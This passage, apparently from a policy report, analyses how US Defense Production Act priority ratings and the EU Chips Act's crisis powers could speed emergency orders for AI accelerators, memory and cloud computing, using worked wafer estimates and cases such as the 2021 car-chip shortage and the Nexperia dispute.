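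Memory dies are much smaller than processor dies. If 500 fit on a wafer and 70% of them end up in working stacks, the order needs about 6,900 memory wafers, more than six times the number of processor wafers. By this rough estimate, a rating on the processor wafers covers only a small part of the silicon in the order.

Memory makers cannot easily find those wafers elsewhere in their plants. Ordinary memory chips lack the vertical connections that a stack needs, so a half-finished wafer of phone memory cannot be used instead. Memory makers have also already moved capacity to high-bandwidth memory. According to SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the chip industry's trade association to four cabinet secretaries, they are running their existing plants at full capacity. SEMI expects the industry to spend $52 billion on equipment for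 300-millimetre memory plants in 2026, 29% more than in 2025. Most of that equipment will arrive too late for an emergency order placed this year.

The packaging plant needs wafers too, for the base that carries each processor and its memory. If each base wafer serves 15 accelerators, another rough assumption, the order needs about 1,670 base wafers. Packaging and testing usually take weeks and cannot begin until both the processors and the memory arrive.

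Speeding up one step may therefore not deliver accelerators any sooner. Suppose the processors take three months to make, the memory, made at the same time, takes four, and packaging and testing then take one. The first finished accelerators appear after five months. They still take five months if only the foundry halves its time, because the memory still takes four. If the memory maker also halves its time, the total falls to three months.

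Time is the main limit on an order for 25,000 accelerators, but volume would also matter for an order of a million. The processors for the larger order would take about 41,700 wafers, nearly half of N2's monthly wafer starts by Borecraft's lower estimate, and the memory would take about 274,000. Memory might then be the hardest part to find. Mint's *America is behind on memory chips* reports that executives at the three main producers expect the shortage to last anywhere from another 12 months to several years.

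### What a rating cannot create

Priority helps only if the foundry can already make the chip. The foundry needs a finished design, a mask set and a qualified process. Designing an advanced chip usually takes years. A mask set, which contains dozens of patterned plates, takes weeks to make and can cost tens of millions of dollars. A qualified process is one the foundry has tested enough to know it produces reliable chips.

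These requirements also make it hard to switch factories. A designer draws its circuits to fit one foundry's process, so it cannot send the same files to Intel or Samsung if TSMC's plants stop. Even moving a product between two TSMC plants may require qualifying it again. TSMC advertises "lower-cost product requalification" as a benefit of running its largest plants under one management system, which implies that some requalification is still needed.

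A foundry cannot convert wafers that it has started for another customer, because the first layers form the transistors of a particular chip. A wafer started as a phone processor, for example, cannot be finished as an accelerator. If an agency needs a new chip for an emergency, a priority rating can put its prototypes near the front of the queue, but engineers still have to finish the design.

Small additions to an order also take time, and a priority rating would not eliminate the steps involved. Europractice (2025), which gives European universities and companies access to shared prototype runs at TSMC, estimates shipment dates for batches of fewer than 200 dies and says additional samples may take another one to three weeks. Adding the tiny metal bumps that connect a chip to its package takes four days.

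### Older defence chips

Most military chips suit the rating system better. Suppose a missile programme needs 2,000 guidance chips of 50 square millimetres each. About 1,300 fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so if 90% work, two wafers are enough. A single lot of 25 wafers would yield nearly 30,000 working chips, about 15 times what the programme needs.

American plants can also make many of these chips, so the rating still has legal force. GlobalFoundries and SkyWater make defence chips in the United States on older processes. Micron's Virginia plant, the country's only commercial memory plant, makes older products for the defence, aerospace, car and industrial markets, according to Mint. An official with a rated order for one of these products can ask an American plant manager to run one lot sooner.

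The likely difficulty is that the production line may no longer exist. A foundry may close an old process because too few commercial customers want it, and the DPAS does not require a supplier to provide something it no longer makes. Defence programmes often buy a last batch before the line closes, which protects them better than placing a priority-rated order afterwards.

Price is also a growing problem. *Financial Markets Are Sounding the Alarm on Memory Chips*, from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that memory prices rose by about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. AEI points out that AI companies can outbid defence contractors for scarce memory. A rating would help a contractor, at least with a supplier in the United States, because the supplier could not reject the order in favour of a higher bidder.

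### Where the order loses legal force

An accelerator order crosses the US border several times. A US rating has no legal force abroad, so whether it is binding at each stage depends on where the work takes place.

| Stage | Usual location | Does a US rating bind the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Design and sale | United States | Yes |
| Processor wafers | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona | Only in Arizona |
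| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea | No, though the Pentagon can request priority |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly Taiwan | No |
| Server assembly | Asia, Mexico and the United States | Only in the United States |

The designer can still ask a foreign supplier such as TSMC to speed up production under their ordinary contract, and can pay for expedited lots. TSMC has a strong commercial reason to help one of its largest customers. But if TSMC refuses, American officials cannot use the DPAS to make the Taiwanese plant change its schedule. The designer can then only divert its own chips and tell the agency when the rest will arrive.

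Companies that operate in several countries are harder to classify. Micron is an American company with memory plants in Asia, and TSMC has subsidiaries in the United States. The government could place a rated order with the American business and argue that the business must use everything it controls to fill the order. The regulation does not specify how far that obligation would extend to foreign plants. A plant abroad would also have to obey its host government, which might want the same chips.

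The rating can become useful again when a foreign supplier needs something from the United States. Under the DPAS rules, a foreign company may ask the Pentagon for permission to place rated orders with American suppliers in support of an approved programme (eCFR, *Special Priorities Assistance*, 2026). A Korean memory maker working on the agency's order might therefore get priority for an American machine part. If a shortage of American parts were causing the delay, this could help more than any request to the memory maker.

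### Arrangements with allies

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, can use security of supply arrangements to seek priority from suppliers in some allied countries. The arrangements also let those countries ask American companies for priority. The department lists arrangements with eighteen countries. Germany and India have joined the sixteen named in the 2024 DPAS text. Canada has a separate memorandum with the Commerce Department.

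None of these arrangements legally obliges a foreign company to move an American order forward. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021) describes them as non-binding. The trade publication Defense and Munitions, reporting the Pentagon's announcement of the arrangement with South Korea, which matters most for memory chips, also described it as "bilateral, non-binding."

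In its announcement of the agreement with Estonia, the Department of War offered assurances under the DPAS, so officials can turn an approved Estonian request into a rated order that binds an American supplier. Estonian companies, by contrast, may join a voluntary code of conduct in which they promise "every reasonable effort" to give American orders priority.

Many partners have not yet published such a code. The Department of War lists codes for Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but not for South Korea or Japan. If a company has not joined a code, American officials can ask its country's defence ministry to persuade it to join or to help in some other way. This might work well in a short crisis when both governments want the same result. It is less likely to work if the ally's own hospitals, armed forces or carmakers are short of the same chips.

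In 2021, when only eight countries had arrangements, the Congressional Research Service identified the risk that a foreign company might benefit from priority in the United States and then fail to prioritise US orders in an emergency. It suggested that Congress could discourage this by suspending an arrangement after improper non-compliance. But suspending the arrangement with South Korea during a memory shortage would further reduce US access to Korean memory.

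The arrangements also cover only the Pentagon's own contracts, subcontracts and orders. If the Department of Health and Human Services wanted to buy accelerators to forecast an epidemic, it would have no clear right to use the arrangements. It might have to persuade the Pentagon to buy the accelerators for it.

Taiwan has no such arrangement. The lack of formal diplomatic relations may be one reason, although the two governments cooperate on many other matters. An arrangement could give officials a contact and an agreed procedure for urgent orders. It would not give them control over TSMC's production schedule, because no existing arrangement provides that kind of control.

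### What production in Arizona changes

TSMC also makes advanced wafers in Arizona. In October 2025, TSMC and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer produced there. A rating has legal force at this plant, so an American designer could pass on its rated order and expect TSMC to schedule the agency's wafers first. Conditions attached to chip subsidies may also give the government influence.

When TSMC announced the site in 2020, it planned to start 20,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the agency's 1,040 wafers would be about 5% of a month's starts. The plant could accept the order without stopping most of its other work if it already made the accelerator the agency wanted. Otherwise, the order would have to wait for masks and qualification.

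The finished wafers would still need packaging and memory, and the United States has little capacity for either. Blackwell wafers from Arizona have depended on advanced packaging lines in Taiwan. A rated order could therefore apply in full during the three months the plant takes to make the wafers, then lose its force when they leave the country.

New memory plants will change this slowly. Mint reports that Micron's first new factory in Idaho will begin to increase production in mid-2027. But Micron plans to bring packaging for high-bandwidth memory to the United States only after it completes its second Idaho plant in late 2028. SK Hynix, a Korean company, expects to open the first American packaging plant for this memory in 2028 and start mass production a year later, but it will still ship the memory chips from South Korea.

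By about 2030, a priority rating might cover much more of an accelerator's production than it does now. The rating would matter most if Asian suppliers were still operating but had more orders than they could fill. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, the American plants would be far more valuable, but so many government and private customers would need them that a single rated order might not be enough. Officials would probably have to use allocation.

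### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Governments faced a smaller version of this problem in 2021. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and foundries had sold the capacity to makers of computers and other electronics. When car sales recovered, the carmakers had to wait behind those customers. By one estimate, the industry built 7.7 million fewer cars that year because of the shortage.

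In *Letter to President Joe Biden*, dated February 24, Senators Rubio and Coons (2021) asked the President to invoke the DPA, writing that this would be "a fast and appropriate policy response". They mentioned the car factories that had stopped production but did not ask for rated orders for car chips. They wanted the President to encourage American companies to keep their domestic production capacity, or to require them to if necessary.

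The first part of this request fits Title III, the Act's funding power. The second part fits the Act less clearly, because Title I does not plainly let the President order a company to keep a factory open when no contract requires it. Neither measure would have quickly produced more chips for the factories that had stopped.

Rated orders for car chips would have faced other objections. Many of the plants were in Asia, as Rubio and Coons acknowledged when they blamed the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Ordinary cars do not easily fit the definition of national defense. At the American plants, giving carmakers priority would have taken chips from other customers, possibly including makers of medical equipment. Supporters could answer that the shortage was damaging the whole economy and that some cars and lorries serve essential purposes, but the government would have had to show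 which orders were for those vehicles.

Governments turned to diplomacy instead. In January 2021, Germany's economy minister wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart to ask for help with the shortage, and Taiwan's government said it had received similar requests from the United States and Japan. Taiwanese officials then raised the matter with TSMC. The company promised to prioritize car chips if it could increase its capacity, and began preparing the super hot runs.

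SemiMedia reported that even these runs might take three months or longer to deliver. TSMC later said that its output of microcontrollers, the small control chips that carmakers needed most, would be about 60% higher in 2021 than in 2020. Part of that increase may have come from other changes to its schedule, and the company might have helped its car customers without any diplomatic pressure. Still, the episode shows that a foreign foundry can move a whole class of orders forward when it chooses to.

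The United States came closer to compulsion later that year, when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chip companies for data on their stocks and delivery times and warned that she might have to compel them to provide it if they refused. Such data could help officials find spare chips or discover who was hoarding them, but it would not give the government a place in any company's production queue.

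### Chip orders in 2025 and 2026

No rated order for accelerators or high-bandwidth memory appears to have been made public in 2025 or 2026. The government does not announce most of its rated orders, and many military ones presumably include chips inside larger systems. But a public order on the scale of 25,000 accelerators would be new, and the government has recently used the DPA for other purposes.

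Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* explains that the administration's April 2026 energy decisions, for example, allowed loans, purchases and other support under Title III of the Defense Production Act. In June, President Trump invoked the Act for munitions. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, he used the section on voluntary agreements, which lets companies discuss shared supply problems with the government. Those discussions might include chips for missiles, but the section does not put any order ahead of another.

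For chips, the administration has relied more on trade rules. In January 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips, with exemptions for large American data centres and public-sector uses. It had also reached framework agreements with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan that may reduce their exposure to the tariffs in return for investment in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. This investment may eventually bring more production within reach of the DPA, but it does not move a current order forward.

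An export rule from the same month comes closer to giving American buyers priority. It requires companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 accelerators to China to certify that the shipments will not create a shortage in the American market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). In his *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, welcomed this requirement but doubted that exporters could meet it. The H200 and Blackwell chips use the same scarce type of memory, so every H200 made for China may leave less of it for American buyers.

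The rule can keep some chips available to American customers, but it does not set the order in which those customers are supplied. The agency in the example would still have to compete with every cloud company in the country unless its order also had a priority rating. An export restriction is easier to enforce than a demand for priority at a foreign plant, because the government only has to refuse a licence.

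Carmakers have also found support for restrictions on memory exports. In April 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio urged the Commerce Department to work with domestic memory makers and limit foreign sales until the American car industry had enough chips (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, *Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad*, 2026). Export limits would probably help less than they seem to, because the United States has only one major memory manufacturer and most of the memory Americans buy comes from Asia.

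In June, a group of trade associations warned the Treasury and Commerce secretaries of an "urgent imbalance" in the memory market (NCTA, *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage*, 2026). Uko's *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action* (2026) reported that the shortage could raise prices for cars, medical equipment and telecommunications. A month later, SEMI urged the government to avoid "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions". It preferred tax credits, faster permits and long-term purchase agreements.

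SEMI has a stake in this advice, since its members include the three largest memory makers, which benefit from high prices. Its concern about investment is still reasonable, because memory makers are spending heavily on new plants and might spend less if they expected the government to take their output on unpredictable terms. Howell (2026) also warns, in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, that the present shortage could lead to overcapacity.

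One rated order for 25,000 accelerators would be too small to change those investment plans. Repeated orders, or an allocation that set aside part of the industry's output, might. SEMI also says memory makers already use long-term agreements and "structural allocations" to reserve some supply for critical industries. Companies are therefore already rationing memory themselves, so a government that wanted a share could negotiate for one before resorting to a rating.

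## Priority powers in the European Union

In the European Union, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can put one chip order ahead of others, and only after national governments have voted that a semiconductor crisis exists. A hospital or power company that runs out of chips cannot send its supplier a rated order. The Commission's power comes from the Chips Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which entered into force two years after the car-chip shortage of 2021.

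### From an alert to a declared crisis

The procedure begins when a national authority learns of a serious risk to chip supplies and alerts the Commission. The Commission must then call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, which has representatives from all 27 governments. The Board discusses how serious the disruption is and whether governments should buy chips together. The Commission also consults countries outside the EU and asks national authorities how well prepared their most important chip companies are. An alert does not give officials the power to compel any company to act.

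A crisis under Article 23 must meet two conditions. First, serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade within the EU, must be causing significant shortages of chips or of the materials and intermediate products used to make them. Second, those shortages must prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products used by critical sectors, to the point of seriously harming them. The critical sectors are energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, food, defence and security.

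If the Commission finds concrete and reliable evidence of a crisis, it can propose that the Council, where national ministers vote, activate the "crisis stage". The Council decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither the Commission nor a government that is short of chips can activate the powers alone. The European Parliament receives reports but has no vote.

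The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment or the Council's vote. Ministers might act within days if the danger were obvious, but a country that doubted the evidence could slow them down. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can extend it. The emergency measures end as soon as the crisis stage does. Advanced chips take months to make, so an order imposed near the end of the crisis stage could expire before the plant had finished the chips.

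During the crisis stage, the Commission can require companies throughout the supply chain to report their production capacity and any disruptions. It can ask about stocks, delivery times and each European plant's expected output over the next three months. A company that deliberately or through gross negligence gives false information, or misses the deadline, faces a fine of up to €300,000, or €50,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business. If at least two governments ask, the Commission can also buy chips on behalf of all countries that want to take part.

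### Which plants the Commission can bind

Priority-rated orders under Article 26 mainly apply to plants whose owners have agreed to accept them. Many of these plants have legal status as either integrated production facilities, which make chips or chipmaking equipment and may also handle other steps such as design or packaging, or open EU foundries, which make chips for outside customers. To qualify for either status, a plant must offer some innovation that the EU does not yet have on an industrial scale.

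Companies apply for the status because it brings faster permits and preferential access to EU-supported pilot lines, where they can test new processes. It can also help a government justify a subsidy for the plant. In return, the applicant must explicitly accept the duty to prioritise orders in a crisis, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on the application for an undertaking to obtain the status* (2024). If the Commission withdraws the status early, the duty continues until the date the status was originally due to end.

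A company can also agree to prioritise EU orders in a supply crisis as a condition of public money, much as Japan attaches supply conditions to some chip subsidies. Infineon did so in return for a grant of up to €920 million for a Dresden plant, according to Techzine's *EU approves German €920M subsidy for Infineon factory*. ESMC, TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, made the same commitment for its own subsidy, the European Commission reported. GlobalFoundries and X-FAB did too, according to eeNews Europe's *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m state aid*.

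The list of plants is still short. The Commission granted the first four projects their status on October 16, 2025 (Design & Reuse, 2025). A fifth, Silicon Box's plant in Novara, Italy, followed in March 2026 (European Commission, *Open EU Foundry status granted to innovative chiplet facility*, 2026). Four more companies, Element 3-5, Vishay, KLA and KETEK, were applying when the Commission approved their German subsidies (European Commission, *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities*). Several of the plants covered by these commitments will contribute little for years. Infineon's will reach full capacity in 2031, and X-FAB expects to begin commercial operations in 2029.

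The Commission can also impose a priority order on a chip company that never sought a status or a subsidy. It can do so during a crisis if the company is subject to a priority order from a country outside the EU and that order significantly affects critical sectors. The company must tell the Commission about the foreign order or risk a fine of up to €150,000.

This rule could bring the European and American systems into conflict. Applicants for either status must give an assurance that no foreign public-service obligation will undermine their ability to fill EU orders. If foreign and EU obligations conflict, the European Commission expects applicants to schedule production so that they can meet the EU's demands. GlobalFoundries might find this hard, because its American parent could hold a US rated order for chips that its Dresden plant had to make for European customers.

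### What an order can require

An order can cover chips, intermediate products, and the materials needed to make them, but not finished servers. The customer must belong to a critical sector or supply one. It must also have tried to protect itself, for example by using its stocks, and still be unable to avoid the shortage. The Commission can ask for evidence. A hospital that never kept spare parts might therefore have a weaker claim than one that has used up its reserve.

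After consulting the Board, the Commission imposes the order through a formal decision addressed to the company. The Commission sets the deadline and usually specifies the product and quantity, and in doing so must consider the cost and effort of changing the production schedule. Under the Act, this is a measure of last resort, so the Commission should first establish that ordinary purchasing or a smaller intervention would not be enough.

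The price must be "fair and reasonable". The European Union's notes to the regulation suggest using average market prices over recent years and giving reasons for any increase, such as inflation or higher energy costs. If a chip cost €10 in each of the past two years and costs €19 now, the three-year average is €13, so a supplier could receive €6 less per chip than today's price. American rules are more favorable to the supplier because they let it charge the same price as for comparable unrated orders.

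Before issuing the order, the Commission must let the company comment on the order's details and on whether it can fill it. The Commission cannot issue the order if the plant lacks the capability or capacity to fill it even when putting it first, or if the order would impose an unreasonable economic burden and particular hardship, including a serious threat to the business's survival. As in the United States, a full order book does not by itself prove a lack of capacity, and the company would have to show that it couldn't make the chips even after delaying other customers' orders.

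An accepted order takes precedence over the company's other obligations under private contracts or public law. The company isn't liable for breaking a contract if the breach was necessary to fill the order. It remains liable for any other breach and for defective products.

A company that fails to comply, either deliberately or through gross negligence, can face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €410,000 per working day. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is 0.5%. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the penalty.

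The Commission must also adopt detailed rules for priority orders, including a way to take existing orders into account and prevent unnecessarily large ones. In August 2024, it still said it would adopt those rules later. Without them, a plant manager would not know what procedure to follow to carry out the legal duty.

### What Europe's plants can make

A European agency that wanted the 25,000 accelerators in the earlier example could not get them this way. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the EU's share of global wafer-processing capacity at 8.1% in 2023, or about 1.07 million wafers a month. Making the agency's processors would take only about 0.1% of that volume, but almost none of the EU's plants could make them. All of the EU's limited capacity for the most advanced chips is at Intel's plant in Leixlip, Ireland, which does not appear to have either status.

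American companies also supply an estimated 96% of the EU market for data-centre chips. The Commission would therefore have to reject an order for accelerators at most European plants on technical grounds. An order for simpler parts, such as power chips, is more plausible. Infineon makes power chips, which both servers and cars need, and the digital infrastructure sector would qualify for help. Priority for these chips could keep a data centre under construction on schedule if they were the only parts it lacked.

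### Nexperia

The Nexperia dispute of 2025 was the first serious supply shock after the Chips Act took effect. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It processed many of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of the resulting chips to China for packaging.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a national law from 1952. For up to a year, his order barred the chipmaker Nexperia from moving assets or technology, replacing staff or changing its operations without his approval. The government feared that the company's management was endangering production capacity and knowledge in Europe. A court in Amsterdam separately suspended the chief executive. The minister's order was not a priority order, because it did not require Nexperia to make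 any chips or deliver them to a particular customer.

China responded on October 4 by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, later that month and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages, and the parts maker Bosch reduced working hours at some plants. In November, China began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese managers continued to argue over wafer supplies, so deliveries remained uncertain.

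The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage. One likely reason is that car factories are not a critical sector. "Transport" covers those who run transport services and networks, so however large the losses in car sales, officials would have had to show that the shortage was stopping essential vehicles or equipment, such as ambulances.

The Commission also had few plants it could send an order to. It granted the first four projects their status 12 days after China's export ban. Even a plant that could make similar parts would have needed time to start production, and carmakers would have had to test the replacements. Nexperia's European plants could process wafers, but the missing step was packaging, which was done in China. A European priority order could not have reopened the Chinese plant, while negotiations with Beijing addressed that problem directly.

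Information requests might have helped more. Carmakers buy many components from other manufacturers and may not know which components contain a Nexperia chip. The Commission could have asked suppliers about stocks and alternative production, but it could not compel answers without the Council's vote.

The Dutch experience also shows a risk of using emergency powers over companies that depend on foreign plants. The government intervened to protect Europe's supply, but China responded within days by cutting off some of it. A priority order might provoke a similar response if it took chips from customers in a powerful country.

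### The Chips Act 2.0 proposal

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Act. Article 39(1) of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would still define a crisis as requiring both significant shortages and serious harm to critical sectors. The Council would still vote on activation, and the rules and penalties for priority-rated orders would stay largely the same.

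Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) finds that this definition relies on undefined terms such as "serious disruptions" and "significant shortages", which give the Commission considerable freedom to decide what counts as a crisis. But the law firm considers the requirement for concrete and reliable evidence a meaningful safeguard, because a suspicion or a speculative risk would not satisfy it.

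Freshfields gives the example of a war, blockade or natural disaster that stops production at the manufacturer of about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. That could plausibly meet both parts of the test. But priority-rated orders would help very little in such a crisis, because Europe has almost no plants that could make the missing chips.

The main change is that more kinds of company could have to accept these orders. "European semiconductor technology initiatives" would replace the two existing statuses and could include makers of equipment and materials, packaging plants and some chip designers. Large cross-border "strategic projects" would form a new category with similar duties. Because the EU has no flow-down rule, the Commission has to order materials or packaging separately, and the longer list would let it bind more of their suppliers.

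One of the strategic projects would be an advanced European foundry for AI chips, where pilot production could take place between 2030 and 2033. If the project succeeded, the Commission might eventually be able to impose an order for accelerators.

The Commission would also gain the power to require information from individual companies once it had called an emergency Board meeting, even before the Council activated the crisis stage. This power would apply to companies that sell products or services in the EU, which could include a foreign chip designer. Companies that gave wrong or misleading answers could be fined up to €300,000.

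Companies could avoid individual requests by joining a new data-sharing platform, which would combine their information and warn of likely shortages. Production plants with one of the new statuses would have to join. The Commission expects to spend about €70 million to support the platform. It estimates that an information request would take a large company up to ten working days of staff time and cost about €2,783. Its highest estimate of the cost of a single round of requests is €1.34 million, which implies roughly 480 companies.

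### Reasons and objections

The Commission cites the Nexperia case as one reason for acting. Its evaluation of the Act's first two years found that officials know too little about supply chains to prepare properly for a crisis. The Board had improved coordination between governments, but data remained fragmented and companies were reluctant to share sensitive details. The case for earlier information requests is therefore fairly strong, since officials can't choose a sensible response without knowing which parts are missing.

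The evidence for priority-rated orders is much weaker. The European Commission claims that no other measure would be as effective at keeping critical sectors supplied in a shortage. But the EU has no experience of using such orders, and long-term contracts or larger stocks might work better for many chips. The Commission simulated a supply disruption with national governments in 2025 and plans to publish a crisis-management plan by mid-2027.

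Companies have good reasons to be cautious, since an order can force a plant to disappoint customers who may not come back. SEMI's objections to intervention in the American memory market apply here too. Freshfields says the EU measures could "reach deep into corporate autonomy" and expects debate over the wider range of companies covered. The firm advises businesses on such rules, so it has an interest in stressing the risks, but the proposal does cover more companies.

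Most complaints in the Commission's consultation concerned other problems, such as slow permits, high energy costs, a lack of investment and weak European demand for advanced chips. A stronger emergency power would solve none of these. It might make a subsidised European plant slightly less attractive to investors, although faster permits could outweigh that disadvantage.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version in January 2026. It asked for clearer objectives, better cost estimates and more evidence on Europe's production needs. In March it accepted a revised version with reservations, including about the risk of spending resources inefficiently. Its published criticisms were mainly about industrial policy, so they do not show whether the emergency powers would work.

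The draft also needs corrections. According to its discussion of fundamental rights, the Commission could request information only after the crisis stage is activated, but Article 38 would allow mandatory requests earlier. Another provision is meant to keep former strategic projects bound by the rules on priority-rated orders after they lose their status, but it mistakenly cites the article on common purchasing, which places no duty on a plant. A company could use that mistake to challenge an order if lawmakers left it in.

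On August 27, 2026, the text was still a Commission proposal, according to Freshfields. The European Parliament and the Council must agree on a final version before it can replace the 2023 Act, which remains in force.

### Is there a European power over cloud capacity?

Under the Chips Act, the companies that may have to fill orders for chips in a crisis are chipmakers and others in the chip supply chain. Cloud companies could benefit from such an order because they belong to the digital infrastructure sector, but the Act does not let the Commission take computing time from their customers.

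The EU has a broader emergency law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026. Once the Council activates the law's emergency mode, the Commission can ask companies to give priority to important goods that are in short supply. A company may refuse, but if it accepts, the request takes precedence over its other contracts. The law does not cover chips, which fall under the Chips Act. The Commission might be able to ask a server manufacturer to supply a public data centre first. However, these requests apply to goods, so they would not cover computing time on a cloud provider's servers.

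The European Commission describes the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, part of the same package as the Chips Act 2.0, as a way to develop new data centres and increase demand for advanced AI chips. The Act could eventually give Europe more computing power. Moving existing customers off cloud providers' machines in an emergency would require a specific power over those providers, which the Commission's description does not mention.

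National governments may have stronger powers. France's defence code, for example, allows the government to requisition services as well as goods, so a French order might cover a data centre in France. It would not give the Commission or another EU country control over the centre's capacity. The Dutch law used against Nexperia concerns the availability of goods, so it would be a poor basis for demanding access to cloud computing.

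### The European and American powers compared

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An approved national defense programme, with no declared emergency required | A Council vote that activates the crisis stage |
| Scope | Most industrial goods, with separate systems for food, energy, health and transport | Chips, intermediate products and materials |
| Companies covered | Generally any supplier of the item | Plants with a special status, companies that agreed in return for public support, and some that are subject to foreign priority orders |
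| Who receives the goods | Government agencies and their contractors | Users in critical sectors and their suppliers |
| Effect on suppliers further up the chain | They must accept the same rating | The Commission needs a separate order |
| Maximum penalty for refusing an order | $10,000 and one year in prison | 1.5% of daily turnover for each working day |

The American power is easier to use and covers far more companies. An agency can place a rated order as part of its normal purchasing, and in an emergency it can require an answer within hours. The Commission must gather evidence, consult the Board, win a vote in the Council and hear the company before issuing its order. These steps protect companies from unnecessary interference, but they make the European power too slow for a need that must be met in a few days.

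EU rules cover civilian users more explicitly than US rules do. A water company or food producer can benefit from a priority-rated order because its sector is on the list, even if it has no connection to defence. In the United States, officials would first have to link the purchase to an approved programme, perhaps one for critical infrastructure or emergency preparedness. That might be easy for a damaged water system but harder for an ordinary food company that had run out of chips.

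The European penalty would probably affect a large company more than the American fine would. At €410,000 a day, the company in the earlier example would pay more for its first hour of delay than the maximum American fine. But US officials can also seek an injunction or prosecute individuals, and they have long experience enforcing rated orders. The Commission would be using its power for the first time, and the company could dispute whether the order was feasible and what counts as a fair price.

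## Whether a priority rating can reach cloud computing

The DPA does not mention cloud computing, and no court appears to have decided whether an agency can place a rated order for it. The wording of the Act suggests that an agency can, at least when it wants a service the provider already sells. The government's position is weaker if the agency wants that service on different terms, and weaker still if it wants something the provider has never offered.

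### Materials, services and facilities

The priority power in section 101 applies to contracts, and renting accelerators requires a contract. But the President has delegated the power to departments by type of material, service or facility, so an agency placing a rated order still has to show that computing time falls into one of these categories.

Cloud computing fits most naturally under "services", which the Act defines to include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the production or use of an industrial resource, or to other national defense programmes. If Homeland Security had approved an epidemic-forecasting programme, running the servers that produce the forecasts would be an effort needed for it.

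A provider could object that "effort" means human work, and that a customer who rents a server usually starts the job through software without dealing with anyone. This objection seems weak because the provider's staff keep the machines powered, cooled and repaired, and because the definition uses the word "includes", so its list of examples is not exhaustive.

Even if a court accepted the objection, the government would have two other arguments. The first is that servers are materials, and the Act's definition of materials includes services ancillary to their use. The second is that a data centre is a facility, and the definition of facilities includes services relating to the use of a building. Government lawyers would probably still prefer to call computing a service, because the section 101(b) findings apply only to control of a material in the civilian market.

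Existing practice also supports coverage of cloud computing. Agencies regularly use the priority power for software and information technology services, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The Biden administration also used the DPA to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, in an executive order that has since been rescinded. The order shows that a President considered AI to be within the Act's scope, but it relied on the information-gathering power in Title VII, so it doesn't show that Title I can compel anyone to supply AI.

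### Commerce and the exclusion for communications

If computing time is covered, Commerce is responsible for it as an industrial resource. A provider may still need help from another department. For example, if it has enough accelerators but not enough electricity to run them, only the Energy Department can give it priority for power.

The DPAS's priority and allocation powers also do not apply to communications services subject to Executive Order 13618, a 2012 order on keeping the government's communications working in an emergency. This exclusion might seem to cover the cloud. The excluded services have their own priority schemes, such as Telecommunications Service Priority, which requires telephone and data carriers to install or restore registered lines before others.

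Renting accelerators differs from buying communications, because the agency is paying for calculations and the network only carries the data in and the results out. Similarly, the Communications Act of 1934 defines telecommunications as sending information without changing its form or content, and puts storing and processing information in a separate category. A provider could still argue that it is in the communications business, because customers reach its machines over a network, and the largest cloud companies own long-distance fibre cables and sell private connections to their data centres.

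The exclusion is therefore unlikely to block a rated order for computing time, but it could affect part of a larger purchase. If the agency also needed a new high-capacity line from its building to the data centre, it would probably have to request priority for the line under the telecommunications scheme and place a rated order only for the accelerators.

### The President's wartime power over communications

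Section 706 of the Communications Act gives the President separate powers over communications. Each applies in different circumstances and to different equipment:

| Power | When the President can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Give essential messages priority | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Carriers subject to the Act |
| Close radio stations or put them under government control | After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves |
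| Close wire facilities or put them under government control | After proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States | Facilities and stations for wire communication |

The power over wire facilities comes closest to what an agency would need. Congress added it in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It lets the President authorise a department to use or control a facility and its equipment, with just compensation for the owner. This is more like requisition than a rated order, because the government could run the facility itself instead of waiting for the owner to reschedule customers.

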